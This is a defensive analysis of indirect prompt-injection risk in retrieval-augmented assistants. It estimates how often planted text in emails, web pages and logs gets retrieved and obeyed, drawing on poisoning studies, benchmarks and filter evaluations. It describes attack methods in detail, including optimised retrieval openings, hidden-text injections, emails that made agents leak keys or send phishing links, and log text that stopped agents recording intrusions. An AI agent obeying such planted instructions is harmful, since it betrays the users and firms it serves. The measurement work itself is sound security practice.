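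Google repeated the scan on several editions of the archive and found that the number of pages in its malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The post does not give the counts, which matter because a rise from 25 pages to 33 could easily be chance, while a rise from 2,500 to 3,300 could not. At this rate the number would triple in a year, but one three-month interval is weak evidence that the growth will continue.

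Google expects growth for reasons partly separate from the 32%. It argues that attackers weigh costs against benefits, and that until recently even a compromised AI system often failed to carry out malicious actions reliably. Google says systems are now more capable, which makes them better targets, and attackers are using AI agents to automate their own work, which lowers those costs. If this is right, last year's number of campaigns is too low an estimate for next year's, though it would be hard to say by how much.

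Researchers disagree on how organised the activity is. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports findings from Google and the security company Forcepoint. Neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and takes this as a sign of organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues also found repetition, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of their injections, but say that it does not show coordination. People can copy a phrase from a blog post without knowing each other. However, one of their templates appeared on 1,018 hosts, with almost exactly one page on each, which looks more like the work of a single operator or piece of software than of a thousand people acting independently.

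### Why eight per million is not the firm's attack rate

Suppose the firm's assistant indexes 5,000 pages from 20 suppliers' websites. At 8 per million pages, the firm should expect 0.04 pages with an injection. The scan found injections on 285 of 24.8 million hosts, about 11 per million, and at that rate the firm should expect 0.0002 affected sites. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than 150, mostly because one owner can put the same text on hundreds of pages. That would be one campaign, so the count of hosts is closer to the unit that A requires when site owners place the text. The count of pages is closer for a job board, where a different person may have written each advert.

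The firm can't tell from either figure how often anyone will attack it. A search for known phrases misses text that an attacker has disguised, written in another language or put in an image, so Khodayari and colleagues call their figures a lower bound on explicit text injections. They add that a hostile site could show the injection only to particular AI agents and serve Common Crawl a clean page. Common Crawl also omits most pages behind a login, including most social media.

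Other features of the count make it too high for a RAG application. At least 45% of the injections in the Common Crawl data were in HTTP headers, technical fields that a server sends before the page. Software that extracts page text for an index would normally discard them. Many of the rest are notices against copying or traps for bots, which the firm may not count as attacks. Since nobody knows how many injections the scan missed, there is no way to calculate a corrected figure.

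A more basic problem is that the rate per million treats the firm's pages as a random draw from the web. Someone who wants this firm's customer records would choose a place its assistant reads, and the easiest is the mailbox. An email sent there would never appear in a web crawl. A scan of the public web can help estimate what the firm might run into by accident, but it provides almost no information about an attacker who has targeted the firm, or about any of the private sources in the table.

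### Attacks on assistants in use

The Barracuda case is more relevant to the mailbox. The email was a conventional phishing message with a password-protected attachment. If the recipient overlooked the email, its hidden instructions could make the assistant's summary describe it as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda's other real-world examples include an invoice email with hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false task to change a supplier's payment details. Mascellino notes that Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and reports no case of an assistant complying. Still, the case shows that criminals have begun to write for the assistant as well as the person, so A is no longer zero for an ordinary business mailbox.

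Evidence of successful attacks is thinner. According to Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, Adrien Merveille of the security company Check Point describes attackers who planted text in a company's logs and got the AI agents reading them to stop recording the attackers' activity. If the account is accurate, the attack succeeded through a source that few people would think to list. But the company is unnamed, and the story comes from a vendor of security products. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools for attacks of this kind on AI agents, which suggests intent but doesn't show that the tools have been used.

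Most other published cases are demonstrations. Researchers discovered both EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email extract confidential data, and ReLeak, a group of three flaws in the same product. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that ReLeak also started with an incoming email, that Microsoft patched all three flaws between September and November 2026, and that Cato AI Labs, which found them, knew of no affected customers. Because researchers run the campaign themselves in a demonstration, the result can inform estimates of R, F and E, but it affects A only because publication gives other people a method to copy.

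None of these accounts names an organisation that has confirmed losing data through text planted in its assistant's corpus. Such losses may be rare, or victims may not notice them. In GeminiJack, the employee would have received the answer she asked for and seen nothing wrong, and Cato can only know about customers who found out and told somebody. The lack of confirmed victims is therefore decent evidence against widespread, easily noticed attacks, but poor evidence against a few that are hard to notice.

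### Keeping planted text out

Restricting write permissions is the most direct way to reduce A. The firm can stop indexing files shared from outside, which removes the shared-document route that GeminiJack used, and can let only named editors change the pages an assistant reads. Suppose outsiders mount six campaigns a year through shared files and two through supplier websites. Excluding the shared files reduces A from eight to two if the attackers who used them give up. Some may move to the websites instead, so the true reduction is probably smaller. The firm can't exclude outside content from the mailbox assistant, which exists to read what outsiders send.

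A provenance record shows who wrote each chunk and how it arrived. It prevents nothing by itself, but it lets the search exclude outside text when the question doesn't need it, and it makes cleanup easier. Once somebody finds one planted email, the firm can remove everything else from that sender, including copies that employees saved to the wiki, if the provenance record was kept with those copies.

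The firm could go further by keeping outsiders' text in one index and its own in another, and letting the assistant that opens customer records search only the second. For that assistant, A then includes only the campaigns that get in through employees or their accounts. Barracuda likewise advises treating external content as data and keeping it apart from instructions. But the separation has to last until the text reaches the model. If an assistant searches both indexes and puts the results into one context, planted text sits beside everything else, as it would with a single index.

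Barracuda also recommends stripping hidden elements and invisible characters from content before any AI system reads it. This should work well against the injections now on the web, since about 87% of those Khodayari and colleagues found were invisible to human visitors. It does not remove a visible instruction halfway through a long email, and attackers who encounter the filter have an obvious reason to write that way. Barracuda says that no single control would stop every variation.

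Expiry removes text from the index after a set period. By the formula above, four campaigns a year with a five-year retention period leave the texts of about 20 campaigns in the index at any time, and a six-month period leaves two. Expiry reduces R and leaves A unchanged. It also makes the application less useful, because engineers often want the old correspondence that it deletes. An attacker can also send the email again.

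A filter can double as a measuring instrument if it logs what it blocks, and Barracuda recommends monitoring for repeated attempts. The log counts only the campaigns that failed to get in, so the firm still has to estimate the rest. If the filter catches a share c of all campaigns, then

A = blocked campaigns a year × (1 − c) / c.

If the filter catches 90% of campaigns, nine blocked campaigns imply that one got through. If it catches half, they imply that nine did. The firm can estimate the catch rate, c, by sending itself test messages, but the estimate will be too high if real attackers disguise their messages better than the test writers do.

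## Whether the planted text is retrieved

R is the probability that at least one question retrieves the planted text. A stranger's email can sit in the heating firm's mailbox for a year without effect if no engineer asks a question that retrieves it. R depends on how well the planted text matches the questions people ask and on how well the firm's own documents match them, because the model receives only a few passages and the planted one has to displace another.

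### The retrieval condition

Engineers call the K passages that the application keeps for each question the top K. Write s(q, d) for the score that the search gives passage d on question q, and c(q) for the K-th highest score among the legitimate passages. A single planted passage p reaches the context if

s(q, p) > c(q).

Suppose K is 5 and an engineer asks what a replacement pump costs. The firm's five best passages score 0.81, 0.79, 0.74, 0.70 and 0.66. A planted email that scores 0.68 is retrieved in place of the passage at 0.66. Even an email that answers the question poorly is retrieved if it scores higher than the firm's fifth-best passage.

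A larger K lowers the score that planted text needs to be retrieved. If the firm's tenth-best passage scores 0.52, an email scoring 0.55 gets in at K = 10 but not at K = 5. *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) gives 3 to 5 as common in practice, while the pipeline in *Adaptive Chunking* (2026) fetches 50 candidates, reranks them and gives the model the best ten. With a reranker, planted text has to reach the candidate list and then the final list.

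The condition applies to one question at a time, but R covers every question that staff ask while the text is in the index. An attacker who can't predict any particular question may still get the text retrieved by writing about a topic that engineers ask about every week.

### Splitting, search method and permissions

The search scores chunks, so whether it retrieves the planted instruction depends on which words are in the same chunk. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) explains that developers split documents because one vector for a long document on many subjects dilutes the details. Suppose an attacker adds an instruction to a supplier's catalogue. If the split puts the pump prices in one chunk and the instruction in the next, a question about prices retrieves the first chunk but not the second.

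Chunking rarely separates an instruction planted in an email from the words that attract the search. *An Agile Method for Implementing Retrieval Augmented Generation Tools in Industrial SMEs* (2025) advises treating short items such as emails and incident reports as single chunks, which keeps the two together. Many systems also let neighbouring chunks overlap to avoid losing a sentence at the boundary. *Reducing Redundancy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Chunk Filtering* (2026) notes that much of the indexed text may then appear more than once, which can give an instruction near a boundary a second chance of being retrieved. Changing the chunk size is not a dependable defence. In *Confundo* (2026), a study of poisoning attacks, larger chunks helped some attacks and slightly weakened the study's own attack.

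The search method affects whether planted text is retrieved. Keyword search, which usually uses a formula called BM25, scores a passage by how many of the question's words it contains and gives rare words more weight. Vector search can match a passage that shares no words with the question. Hybrid search combines the two scores, so text that an attacker has tuned for one method may not be retrieved if it scores poorly on the other.

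Thornton tested retrieval with 50 pairs of planted documents, tuned for vector search, in a corpus of 67,941 posts from a security question-and-answer site. Vector search put both documents in the top five for 19 of the 50 pairs, while hybrid search did so for none. But when Thornton tuned the documents for both methods at once, hybrid search retrieved between 20% and 44% of pairs, depending on how it weighted the two scores. In a sample of Wikipedia articles, vector and hybrid search each retrieved all 25 pairs.

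The 19 in 50 also understates the risk of retrieval for most purposes, because this attack needed both documents. At least one of the pair was retrieved for 36 of the 50, and a stranger who sends a single email needs only that email to be retrieved. The Wikipedia pairs were also retrieved for nearly all the harmless questions. Thornton counts this as a failure of the attack, which was meant to stay hidden, but for an assessor estimating R it is about the worst possible result. Hybrid search seems worth having, but one author's 50 attacks don't justify setting R to zero.

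Many company systems also filter by permission, returning only passages that the person asking could open. This limits whom planted text can reach. A file that an outsider shares with one accountant can enter only that accountant's answers, while an email to the shared mailbox can enter the answers of everyone who reads it. The filter doesn't stop an attacker who sends the victim something the victim is allowed to read. It can even help the attacker, because it also removes legitimate passages. An apprentice who can't open the price lists has fewer legitimate passages competing for the five places, so c(q) is lower and a stranger's email is more easily retrieved.

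### Optimised text against eleven corpora

Chang and colleagues published the most thorough test of whether planted text is retrieved in January 2026. They used 11 public search benchmarks, with corpora ranging from thousands of documents to 8.8 million, and took 100 questions from each. For each question, they planted one item containing an instruction to answer "Yes" whatever the question was, then checked whether the item appeared in the top five results.

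On its own, the instruction never ranked in the top five on any corpus. Chang and colleagues then added a short opening, which a program chose by repeatedly trying candidates and keeping those that scored closest to the target question. The program only had to submit text to the embedding model and get vectors back. It needed no access to the corpus or the model's internals, and with a commercial model this cost as little as $0.21 per question. With a ten-token opening, the planted item ranked in the top five for an average of 94% of questions. The rate was above 97% on eight of the corpora and lowest on MS MARCO, a collection of web passages (74%), and ArguAna, a collection of arguments (78%).

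Those results all come from one embedding model. Chang and colleagues also tried eight models, including commercial ones from OpenAI, Voyage AI and Alibaba, on a single corpus of financial questions, and retrieval of the planted text was close to perfect with all of them. Using a larger or newer model gave no visible protection.

A large corpus did not prevent the attack. It worked for almost every question on FEVER, which has 5.4 million documents, and less often on the much smaller ArguAna. The attack was more likely to fail when it faced stronger competition from legitimate documents, which Chang and colleagues measure as the score of the fifth-best legitimate document, or c(q) at K = 5. This score averaged about 0.64 on NFCorpus, a medical collection where the attack never failed. On MS MARCO, it averaged 0.75 for questions where the attack succeeded and 0.82 where it failed.

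Corpus size can matter, since adding documents can raise c(q) and can never lower it. But in a corpus of eight million documents, nearly all are unrelated to any one question, and only the few related ones compete with the planted text. The heating firm may have twenty good passages on its best-selling pump and none on a valve discontinued in 1998, in which case an attacker would have a better chance with text about the valve.

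The attacker has to target a particular question and a particular embedding model, and getting the model wrong reduces retrieval more. When software reworded the questions, the retrieval rate stayed above 90% on eight corpora but fell to about 44% on TREC-COVID, a collection of medical papers. An opening built for a small Qwen embedding model, from Alibaba, worked on OpenAI's model only 10% of the time. Openings built for OpenAI's model worked on other models more often, averaging 74% across the models tested. Keeping the choice of embedding model private may therefore help a little, though an attacker has only a few popular ones to guess from. Chang and colleagues did not test hybrid search or reranking.

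The tests ran the attack through to the end. In a plain RAG set-up with 11 open models, one planted item made nearly every model answer "Yes" on nearly every corpus. The models were from the Vicuna (2023), Llama 3 (2024) and Qwen3 (2025) families, the largest with 32 billion parameters, so all were small or old by the standards of late 2026. The more serious tests used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024, as assistants searching a real archive of company emails. When the planted email contained the optimised opening and the question itself, a team of GPT-4o agents ran code that sent out a secret key in 80% of trials. A single GPT-4o agent did so in 2% of trials, but it emailed a phishing link to all the user's contacts in 98%.

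The search selected that email in at least 98% of trials in each of these tests. The spread from 2% to 98% therefore comes from what happened after retrieval, which F and E cover.

### Pages built around the question

In *SearchInject*, by contrast, 85% to 94% of the planted pages reached the top ten before any filtering, depending on the search method. Zhou and colleagues, who published this filter study in November 2026, wrote the pages to fixed patterns without using a program to optimise them. For example, one kind of page copied most of a relevant scientific abstract and added an instruction, and another opened with a summary written for the question.

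Chang and colleagues found that unoptimised text was never retrieved, while Zhou and colleagues found that it nearly always was. Both used SciFact, a collection of scientific abstracts, so the corpus can't explain the difference. Planted text reaches the top ten results more easily than the top five, but not by enough to explain it either. The results differ because Chang and colleagues planted a bare instruction that contained nothing about the subject of the question, whereas every page in *SearchInject* was about the question.

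Chang and colleagues' own appendix supports this. They planted false answers to specific questions, without an optimised opening, and the search ranked them in the top five for 46% of questions on one corpus, 56% on another and 100% on a third. In the email tests, including the user's question was enough to get the planted email into the top five every time in four of the five tasks.

Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, measured how much of the question an attacker needs to know. They planted five documents for each question. When the documents contained the whole question, at least one reached the top ten for 82% to 100% of questions, depending on the corpus and search method. *SearchInject* had tested no modern embedding model, so Sung and colleagues added a small one. It was no better at keeping the documents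 out, and at least one reached the top ten for 99% to 100% of questions. The two studies share several authors and a corpus, so they are not independent.

An attacker who knew only part of the question could often get planted text retrieved. On 162 of the longer questions, documents containing two words picked at random from the question were retrieved 40% of the time, and using four words raised this to 90%. The table orders these results by how closely the planted text followed the question.

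| What the planted text contained | Share of questions that retrieved it | Study |
|---|---|---|
| A bare instruction | 0% (top 5) | Chang and colleagues |
| Two words of the question, about a fifth of those that count | 40% (top 10) | Sung and colleagues |
| Four words, about two fifths | 90% (top 10) | Sung and colleagues |
| A false answer to the question | 46–100% (top 5) | Chang and colleagues |
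| The whole question | 82–100% (top 10) | Sung and colleagues |
| A page written around the question | 85–94% (top 10) | Zhou and colleagues |
| A machine-optimised opening | 74–100% (top 5) | Chang and colleagues |

The corpora and search methods differ between rows, so only the broad pattern is informative. An attacker who pastes in a stock instruction fails to get it retrieved, but one who knows roughly what people ask about often succeeds without any special software. These topics can be easy to guess, for example that a heating firm's engineers ask about boilers and pumps.

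In an intermediate case, somebody adds an instruction to a page that people would retrieve anyway. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with product descriptions in *Can It Reach the Generator?*. They edited descriptions that ranked tenth for a shopper's question in seven ways, rebuilt the index and repeated the search. Overall, about 80% stayed among the ten candidates. Only 59% did when the edit was a plain instruction to override the task, because the added words made the description match the question less closely. When a language model had written the edit to suit the question, 88% to 95% did.

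A reranker then cut the ten candidates to five. Only 16% of the descriptions with a plain instruction reached the model under keyword search, and 26% under vector search. Earlier studies had assumed that planted text would reach the model, and an assessor who did the same would put both figures at 100%. The reranker was also a language model, the small Qwen3-8B, which planted text can steer too. When Yin and colleagues fixed the candidate list so that retrieval couldn't fail, the reranker moved the descriptions with a plain instruction from tenth place to about fourth on average. A reranker of this kind can therefore raise R as well as lower it.

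### Filters and rare events

Planted text never passes through a filter on users' questions, as *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) points out, so a retrieval filter has to inspect the passages. The retrieval filter in *SearchInject* scores each of the top 100 candidates for risk, based on its relevance, signs of search manipulation and how much it reads like an instruction. It skips any candidate that scores above a threshold and continues down the list until it has selected ten.

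The filter cut the share of planted pages reaching the top ten from 85–94% to 14–16%. Allowing conservatively for uncertainty, the drop was at least 55 percentage points for every search method. The filter wrongly withheld 0.59% to 0.65% of legitimate results, slightly more than the 0.5% Zhou and colleagues aimed for, and ordinary search quality hardly changed. Filtering only for signs of search manipulation kept out about as many planted pages but harmed ordinary results far more.

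The attackers in these tests did not adapt. Zhou and colleagues finalized every page before the final test, and the filter had seen all four kinds of page in training, though not the same questions or instructions. Even so, instructions phrased like ordinary questions got past it much more often, up to half the time for one category. An attacker who could test against the filter would presumably write more of those. Sung and colleagues tried a simpler filter, which rejects any passage that repeats too many of the question's words. Even its loosest setting, which rejects only passages with nearly all of those words, kept out every document containing the whole question. They caution, however, that the rule was matched to the attack. A stricter setting catches subtler documents but also rejects many good answers, because they repeat the question's words too.

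A false-alarm rate of 0.6% sounds small. Suppose the firm runs a filter over an index of a million passages, ten of which are malicious, which is close to the density of injections that the Common Crawl scan found. Suppose also that the filter detects 80% of malicious passages and wrongly flags 0.6% of the rest. Then

true alarms = 10 × 0.8 = 8,

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.006 ≈ 6,000.

Only one alarm in about 750 is real. In general, if a share p of passages is malicious, and the filter flags a share t of those and a share f of the others, then

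share of alarms that are real = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f).

For half of the alarms to be real, f would have to fall to about 8 in a million. (The 0.6% comes from passages that a search had returned for some question, and might differ over a whole index.) A filter can score very well in a test where half the passages are malicious and still produce mostly false alarms in use. Yin and colleagues measured this effect on a filter they had trained. With equal numbers of attacked and clean documents, about 3% of its alarms were false. With nine clean documents for each attacked one, a ratio still far below 100,000 to one, about 29% were false. The change in proportions alone would raise the figure to roughly 20%, so the clean documents in the second test were probably also a little harder to classify.

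The same filter is more practical for a mailbox. If 20,000 emails arrive in a year and five of them are attacks, it catches four and raises about 120 false alarms, which leaves two or three emails a week for someone to check. The firm can get a similar benefit on a large index by scanning only the text that outsiders wrote. If all ten malicious passages are among 100,000 from outside, the filter still catches eight but raises 600 false alarms instead of 6,000. This benefit quickly disappears if the firm accepts a higher false alarm rate. Abdelnabi and colleagues tuned the classifiers in their email contest to keep the rate below 5%, but a 5% rate on 20,000 emails would mean about a thousand false alarms a year.

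How much false alarms matter depends on what the firm does with them. If a person has to read each one, 6,000 is too many, and the reader will probably tire and let the eight real attacks through with the rest. If the filter skips the passage and takes the next, as in *SearchInject*, no one has to read them. At ten passages a question and a 0.6% error rate, about one question in 17 loses a legitimate passage, usually without much effect on the answer. Errors may fall repeatedly on the same source, though, and Zhou and colleagues warn that the average can hide this. An engineer would notice, for example, if the filter always dropped one supplier's price lists because they are full of commands to order before Friday.

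The reduction in exposure doesn't apply directly to R either, because an attacker can send several texts. If each planted text has a 15% chance of getting past the filter, the chance that at least one of ten gets through would be 80% if they were independent. Texts from one attacker will tend to fail together, so the true chance is probably between 15% and 80%.

### Measuring R with marker documents

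R is easier to measure than most of the other factors because the firm already has the corpus, the search software and, if it keeps logs, the questions. It only needs to add planted text, which can be harmless. A marker document is an ordinary-looking email or page that contains a unique meaningless string and no instruction. The assessor puts markers into a copy of the index, so that their made-up contents don't reach engineers using the live system. The assessor then replays real questions from the logs and counts how often a marker's string appears in the text that the model would receive.

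The markers should be added through the routes an attacker would use, so that they are converted and split as an attacker's text would be. The replay should include every step the live system applies to a question, including rewriting, reranking and filtering by the permissions of the person who asked. Rewriting can have a large effect on what is retrieved. In Chang and colleagues' email tests, the agents often reworded the user's question before searching, and in one task a planted email that repeated the original question was retrieved only 56% of the time.

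A retrieval should count as a success only if the retrieved chunk contains the planted string. *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection* (2026), a study of covert advertising in pages that AI systems retrieve, uses this rule. Without it, a long marker document would score a hit whenever the search returned one of its chunks that lacked the string. The string should therefore sit where an instruction would. The neutral text around it should be about as long as an instruction, since Yin and colleagues' results show that added words can prevent a match. Neutral text is an imperfect substitute for a real injection. On one corpus, Sung and colleagues found that documents with real injection text were retrieved more often than documents with neutral text of the same length, by 3 percentage points under hybrid search and 13 under an older form of vector search.

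R depends largely on who writes the markers. Someone who has read the logs will write markers that match them, which simulates an attacker with inside knowledge. It would be better to have one set written by a person who knows only the firm's website, another by a former engineer, and perhaps a third that copies common questions outright, and to report R for each. The sets represent different types of attacker, so their results can go into separate chains.

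The count also has to match the definition of R. Suppose the assessor plants 40 markers, each standing for one campaign, and replays a year's worth of questions, 6,000 in all. Ten of the markers are retrieved at least once, for a total of 600 retrievals. R is then 10/40, or 25%. The average chance of retrieval per marker per question is 600 / (40 × 6,000), or 0.25%. Treating that as an independent chance on each question would put R near 100%, even though 30 of the markers were never retrieved. If attackers would send five emails each, five markers should count as one campaign. If the logs cover only three months and planted text stays in the index for a year, the measured R is too low. If no marker is retrieved, R may still be well above zero, especially if the assessor planted few.

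Markers contain no instruction, so a filter that looks for instructions will let them through. To measure R with such a filter in place, the assessor needs a second set that carries harmless instructions, such as a request to end the answer with a particular word. The assessor should again count only what reaches the context.

Developers can use the logs to find where the corpus is weak before anyone writes a marker. For each past question, the software can record c(q), the score of the lowest-ranked passage in the top K. Scores from different embedding models aren't comparable, but within one system, the questions with the lowest c(q) are those where planted text would need the lowest score to be retrieved. For the heating firm, these might be questions about old valves. Adding a decent page on old valves would raise the score an attacker's text needs, and would also help the engineers.

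## Whether the model follows the planted instruction

A marker document shows whether text reaches the context, but it contains no instructions to follow. Measuring F, the probability that the model follows a planted instruction once it reaches the context, therefore requires a separate test. Published success rates range from under 1% to over 95%. Much of that range comes from who wrote the attacks, how many tries they had, and what the testers counted as a success, though models also differ.

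### Attack success rate

Suppose a test has n cases. Let yᵢ be 1 if the model did what the planted text asked in case i, and 0 if it did not. Then

attack success rate = (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ) / n.

The rate estimates F only if every case is an exposure. A rate over all cases, like the overall rates in Rashidi's tests, already includes retrieval, so an assessor who multiplied it by R would count retrieval twice. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026), a benchmark for RAG systems, divides by all queries, so its rates underestimate F if the search missed the planted page for some of them.

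A tester can ensure that the model sees the planted text by taking a real question and the passages the search returned for it, then replacing the lowest-ranked passage with the planted text. The rest of the prompt should match the live system.

The tester also has to decide what counts as following. Suppose a planted email asks the heating firm's assistant to find a customer's record and send it to an outside address. The assistant might do both, find the record but refuse to send it, or send an empty message. It might also warn the engineer about the email and still send the record. The same runs can therefore give a high rate if any sign of obedience counts and a low one if only full compliance does. Either definition works in the chain if E starts where F stops. If F counts any attempt to obey, E has to cover the remaining steps. If F counts only records that left the firm, it already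 includes most of E, and discounting again for failed sending would make the estimate too low.

### What changes the rate

The rate depends on the model's settings as well as on which model it is. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that 88% of attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded with its reasoning mode off, and that turning the mode on cut the rate by more than 40 percentage points. Cisco's testers played a user who changes approach after each refusal, which a stranger's email can't do. These rates therefore can't be used to estimate F, but an assessor should still test the configuration that the firm runs.

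The environment the model runs in can matter even more. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). In a restricted coding environment, all 200 injection attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The harm requested can also matter. In the email tests by Chang and colleagues, the same GPT-4o model obeyed in 2% or 98% of trials, depending on the harm.

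An instruction is also more likely to work if it fits what the user is doing. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that many successful attacks neither looked harmful nor openly tried to override the user. Some presented the malicious action as a necessary step in the user's own task. In Guo and Wei's benchmark, a fifth of the attacks that still worked against defences occurred where the user's question resembled the planted instruction. At the heating firm, a planted request to forward a price list is easier to pass off as part of the task when an engineer has asked the assistant to deal with the price list than when she has asked about boiler pressure.

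Repeated attempts also raise the success rate, by an amount that depends on how much the texts differ. The prompt's layout, how pages are converted to text, and how success is judged can each change the result, and the studies below give some idea of how much.

### Injections taken from real pages

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether the injections they had found on the web worked. After removing duplicates, they drew 100 injections at random and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. The models included members of the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, DeepSeek and GPT families. Each model received each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs, and the researchers inspected every answer by hand.

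The models followed the injection in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The format made a large difference:

| Format of the page | Injection followed | Model failed to give a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with all markup stripped | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the rendered page's structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models followed 8.0% of the plain-text injections, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. Large open models did no better overall than medium ones (14 successful injections in 1,200 runs, compared with 12 in 2,000), so size seems to help only up to a point.

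Khodayari and colleagues attribute the effect of format to the markup that stripping removes. Most of these injections are in parts of a page that visitors never see. In HTML, the markup shows that the text is hidden, but after stripping, the injection looks like any other sentence. They warn that the low rates for HTML and raw responses don't show resistance, because many of those pages were too long for the model to process. But these failures explain little of the difference. Leaving out the failed runs raises the HTML rate only from 1.1% to about 1.4%, and the rate for snapshots, which rarely caused failures, was also 1.1%. The correction would be larger if most of the failed runs came from the models most likely to follow injections.

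Stripping may also have hidden some injections from the models. Many injections on the web are in the server's headers, which are not part of the plain text taken from a page's HTML. If the sample included any of these, the models never saw them in the plain-text runs, and 3.9% is too low an estimate of F.

The closed models pointed out the injection in 25.1% of runs and the small models in 4.8%. In six runs, a model identified the malicious instruction but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German or by producing the requested output along with a warning. A firm that searches its logs for such warnings therefore can't assume that each one marks a failed attack.

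These rates apply to an assistant that comes across an injection intended for another target. Most of the injections tried to make a crawler produce garbage, a crude instruction to give a model that is summarising a page, and none were written for the models or task in the test. The sample also counted each distinct wording once, although a few templates account for nearly all the injections on the web. An attacker who deliberately emails the firm's mailbox can tailor the instruction to an assistant that answers engineers' questions.

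### Hidden text in a RAG benchmark

Guo and Wei wrote their own injections and obtained much higher rates. They built and indexed 6,200 pages resembling social media posts, then ran questions through a search and a language model, using two sizes of Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, all from 2024 or earlier. Although the prompt included an instruction not to follow instructions in the retrieved passages, the models followed the planted ones in about a quarter of cases.

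The benchmark plants the instruction in different parts of a web page. Some pages have it in hidden or off-screen text, others in image descriptions (alt text) or labels for accessibility software (ARIA). The rest use invisible zero-width characters. Guo and Wei tested three defences. Sanitising removes hidden elements and risky attributes from the page before indexing. Normalising removes invisible characters and replaces lookalike letters with ordinary ones. Attribution makes the model cite a retrieved passage for every sentence and regenerates any sentence without a citation.

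| Where the instruction was | No added defence | Sanitised | Normalised | All three defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Off-screen text | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Image descriptions | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| Accessibility labels | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

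Each cleaning step works against the tricks it targets but does almost nothing about the others, so a firm that deploys only one should expect uneven protection. Sanitising added only about 3% to the response time, and the two steps together cut the share of questions the system could answer by only about two percentage points. About half of the attacks that survived were plain commands in the visible text, which cleaning hidden elements cannot remove. Attribution worked best on those commands, cutting their success by 78%.

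Together with Khodayari and colleagues' results, this suggests that when building an index, it is better to delete hidden elements before stripping the markup. Software that strips the markup first keeps the hidden sentences but removes the evidence that they were hidden.

An automatic judge decided whether each answer in the benchmark had followed the instruction. When Guo and Wei compared it with human labels, it caught 89% of the real successes and reported a success in about 5% of the cases where there was none. (Their published counts add up to 1,400 answers, although they give the total as 1,200.) If a judge catches a share t of real successes and raises false alarms in a share f of the other cases, then

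measured rate = true rate × t + (1 − true rate) × f,

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (t − f).

With t at 0.89 and f at 0.05, the measured average of 24.9% without added defences corresponds to a true rate of about 24%. The same correction would put the 4.7% measured with all three defences below zero, so the judge's false alarm rate must have been lower in the benchmark than in the comparison. Guo and Wei also had people re-score part of the final results, which changed the averages by at most 0.8 points, so 4.7% is probably about right.

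False alarms matter more for a firm that borrows a judge without checking it. If the judge has a 5% false alarm rate, the measured success rate would be about 5% even for a model that never followed a planted instruction. Nasr and colleagues add that attack text can fool automatic judges, which are models too, so they verified their own successful attacks by hand. If a program can check whether the model followed the instruction, for example by looking for a message to a given address, the firm doesn't need a judge.

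### Four kinds of defence inside the model and around it

Guo and Wei's cleaning steps work on the documents. Other defences are meant to make the model, or a component that reads alongside it, treat the retrieved text as data rather than instructions.

Marking is the simplest defense against planted instructions. It adds little overhead and doesn't require access to the model's internals. Spotlighting adds markers to the context to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the request comes last. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft uses spotlighting together with hardened instructions and a separate input filter, Prompt Shields.

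Model makers can also train a model to put the developer's instructions first. They show it many examples in which a document contains a planted instruction, and reward it for continuing with the original task. StruQ and MetaSecAlign are two published versions of this method. Its weakness is that the model learns from the attacks in its training set, and an attacker can write a different one. More examples don't necessarily help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more injections left agents easier to hijack, and notes that a larger collection may just repeat the same attack.

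Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes OpenAI's attempt to avoid relying on a fixed collection of attacks by training an attacking model, GPT-Red, alongside the models it attacks. GPT-Red earns a reward when it makes a defending model fail. The defending models earn rewards for resisting the attack and finishing their original task, which discourages them from refusing everything. As they improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks. One attack it found early fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time but works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model that trained against GPT-Red. OpenAI found no rise in unnecessary refusals.

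An input classifier is a separate, usually much smaller model that scans each text and blocks whatever looks like an injection. Meta's PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor are examples. Because the classifier is separate, a firm can add it to any application, but it also produces false alarms.

The newest approach looks for signs of an injection in the model's internal computations. For every token the model reads, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations or hidden states. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained a linear probe on these numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. A high total indicates that the latest tool output contained an injection. The probe runs just before the model starts to answer, so the application can still intervene.

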